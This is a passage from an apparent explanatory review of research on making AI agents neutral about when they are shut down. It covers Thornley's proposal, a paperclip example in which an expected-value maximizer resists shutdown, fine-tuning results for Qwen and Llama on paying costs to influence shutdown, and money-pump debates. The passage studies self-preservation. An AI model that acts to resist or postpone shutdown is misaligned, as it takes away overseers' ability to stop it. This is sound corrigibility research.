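The outcomes in those prompts were certain. The harder test used gambles, in which the model could pay a cost to make late shutdown more likely. Thornley has an example with the same structure, about an agent that makes paperclips:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
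| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown leaves an agent with one fewer paperclip no matter when shutdown comes, and only makes a late shutdown more likely. An agent that maximizes expected paperclips will still resist, but an agent that satisfies POST doesn't prefer late shutdown to early. Thornley compares the second agent to a customer who likes all the flavors on a prize wheel equally and so won't pay a dollar to bias the spin. He proves that POST, together with conditions of this kind, implies that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths, a property he calls Neutrality.

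The language models moved in the predicted direction. Over 500 prompts, the mean probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. The share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the model's most probable choice fell from 59% to 0.6% in Qwen and from 53% to zero in Llama. How neutral the models are therefore depends on how we choose their answers. If we always took the most probable answer, the models would almost never give something up to influence shutdown. Neutrality requires that they never do so, but they still would in about a quarter of cases if we sampled their answers.

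This is good evidence that directly training one kind of choice can change another kind that never came up in training. The rule the models learned is less clear. The researchers also tried prompts where influencing shutdown gave a better score whichever length resulted, so a neutral agent should do it. Qwen favored influencing shutdown in these cases, and it was close to indifferent when doing so didn't lower the score. Llama remained reluctant even when influencing shutdown would improve its score, which suggests a cruder rule such as "leave shutdown alone". The training prompts also never included a choice between just the worst short option and the worst long one, so success in training doesn't show what either model would do with that pair.

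Thorstad argues that this kind of neutrality makes an agent give up too much. When pressing the button would give a neutral agent in the grid time to collect more coins, the agent still presses it only half the time, no matter how many more it could collect. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. It compares the agent's performance only with the best it could do in a trajectory of the same length.

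Thornley expects agents to face a different kind of choice in the real world. A competent agent would never be completely certain when shutdown will come, so each of its options would leave some chance of every trajectory length, as in the paperclip example. He argues that, given some further conditions, an agent trained this way would maximize expected utility in such choices while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each length. Its preferences among the options it faces would then be complete. The gaps in its preferences are between trajectories whose length is certain, which it would no longer encounter. Those gaps are meant to produce a complete ranking that gives no weight to postponing shutdown.

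### Money pumps

Some arguments for completeness rely on the disadvantages of incomplete preferences, not on the agent's training reward. In a money pump, a series of trades leaves an agent paying for something it could have had for free. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) make a related argument in *Why Not Subagents?* about two people who share a pizza and can each veto a trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If they have mushroom, one of them vetoes a trade for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, the other vetoes a trade for pepperoni. They can do better by agreeing in advance to give up each veto with a probability chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. By the same reasoning, a single agent with incomplete preferences would have an incentive to commit itself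 to more complete ones, but the resulting ranking wouldn't have to match its training reward.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that an agent can avoid such losses by planning ahead and rejecting any plan that it prefers less than another available plan. He also argues that following this rule doesn't gradually complete the agent's preferences, and he proves limits on how far this completion could go in certain cases where the agent can't foresee its later options. Thornley makes a similar argument in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. If an agent foresees the trade from anchovy to pepperoni, it can plan for it. If it doesn't, it won't know that it missed anything, and so has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answers that real agents think about the future without knowing which trades they will be offered, and Thornley responds that they can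 assign probabilities to those trades and plan accordingly. These arguments seem to show that an agent can keep incomplete preferences without knowingly choosing a worse plan, but not that training will leave them incomplete. Thornley concedes that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid, since it can select for better results over many trades even if the agent never thinks about them.
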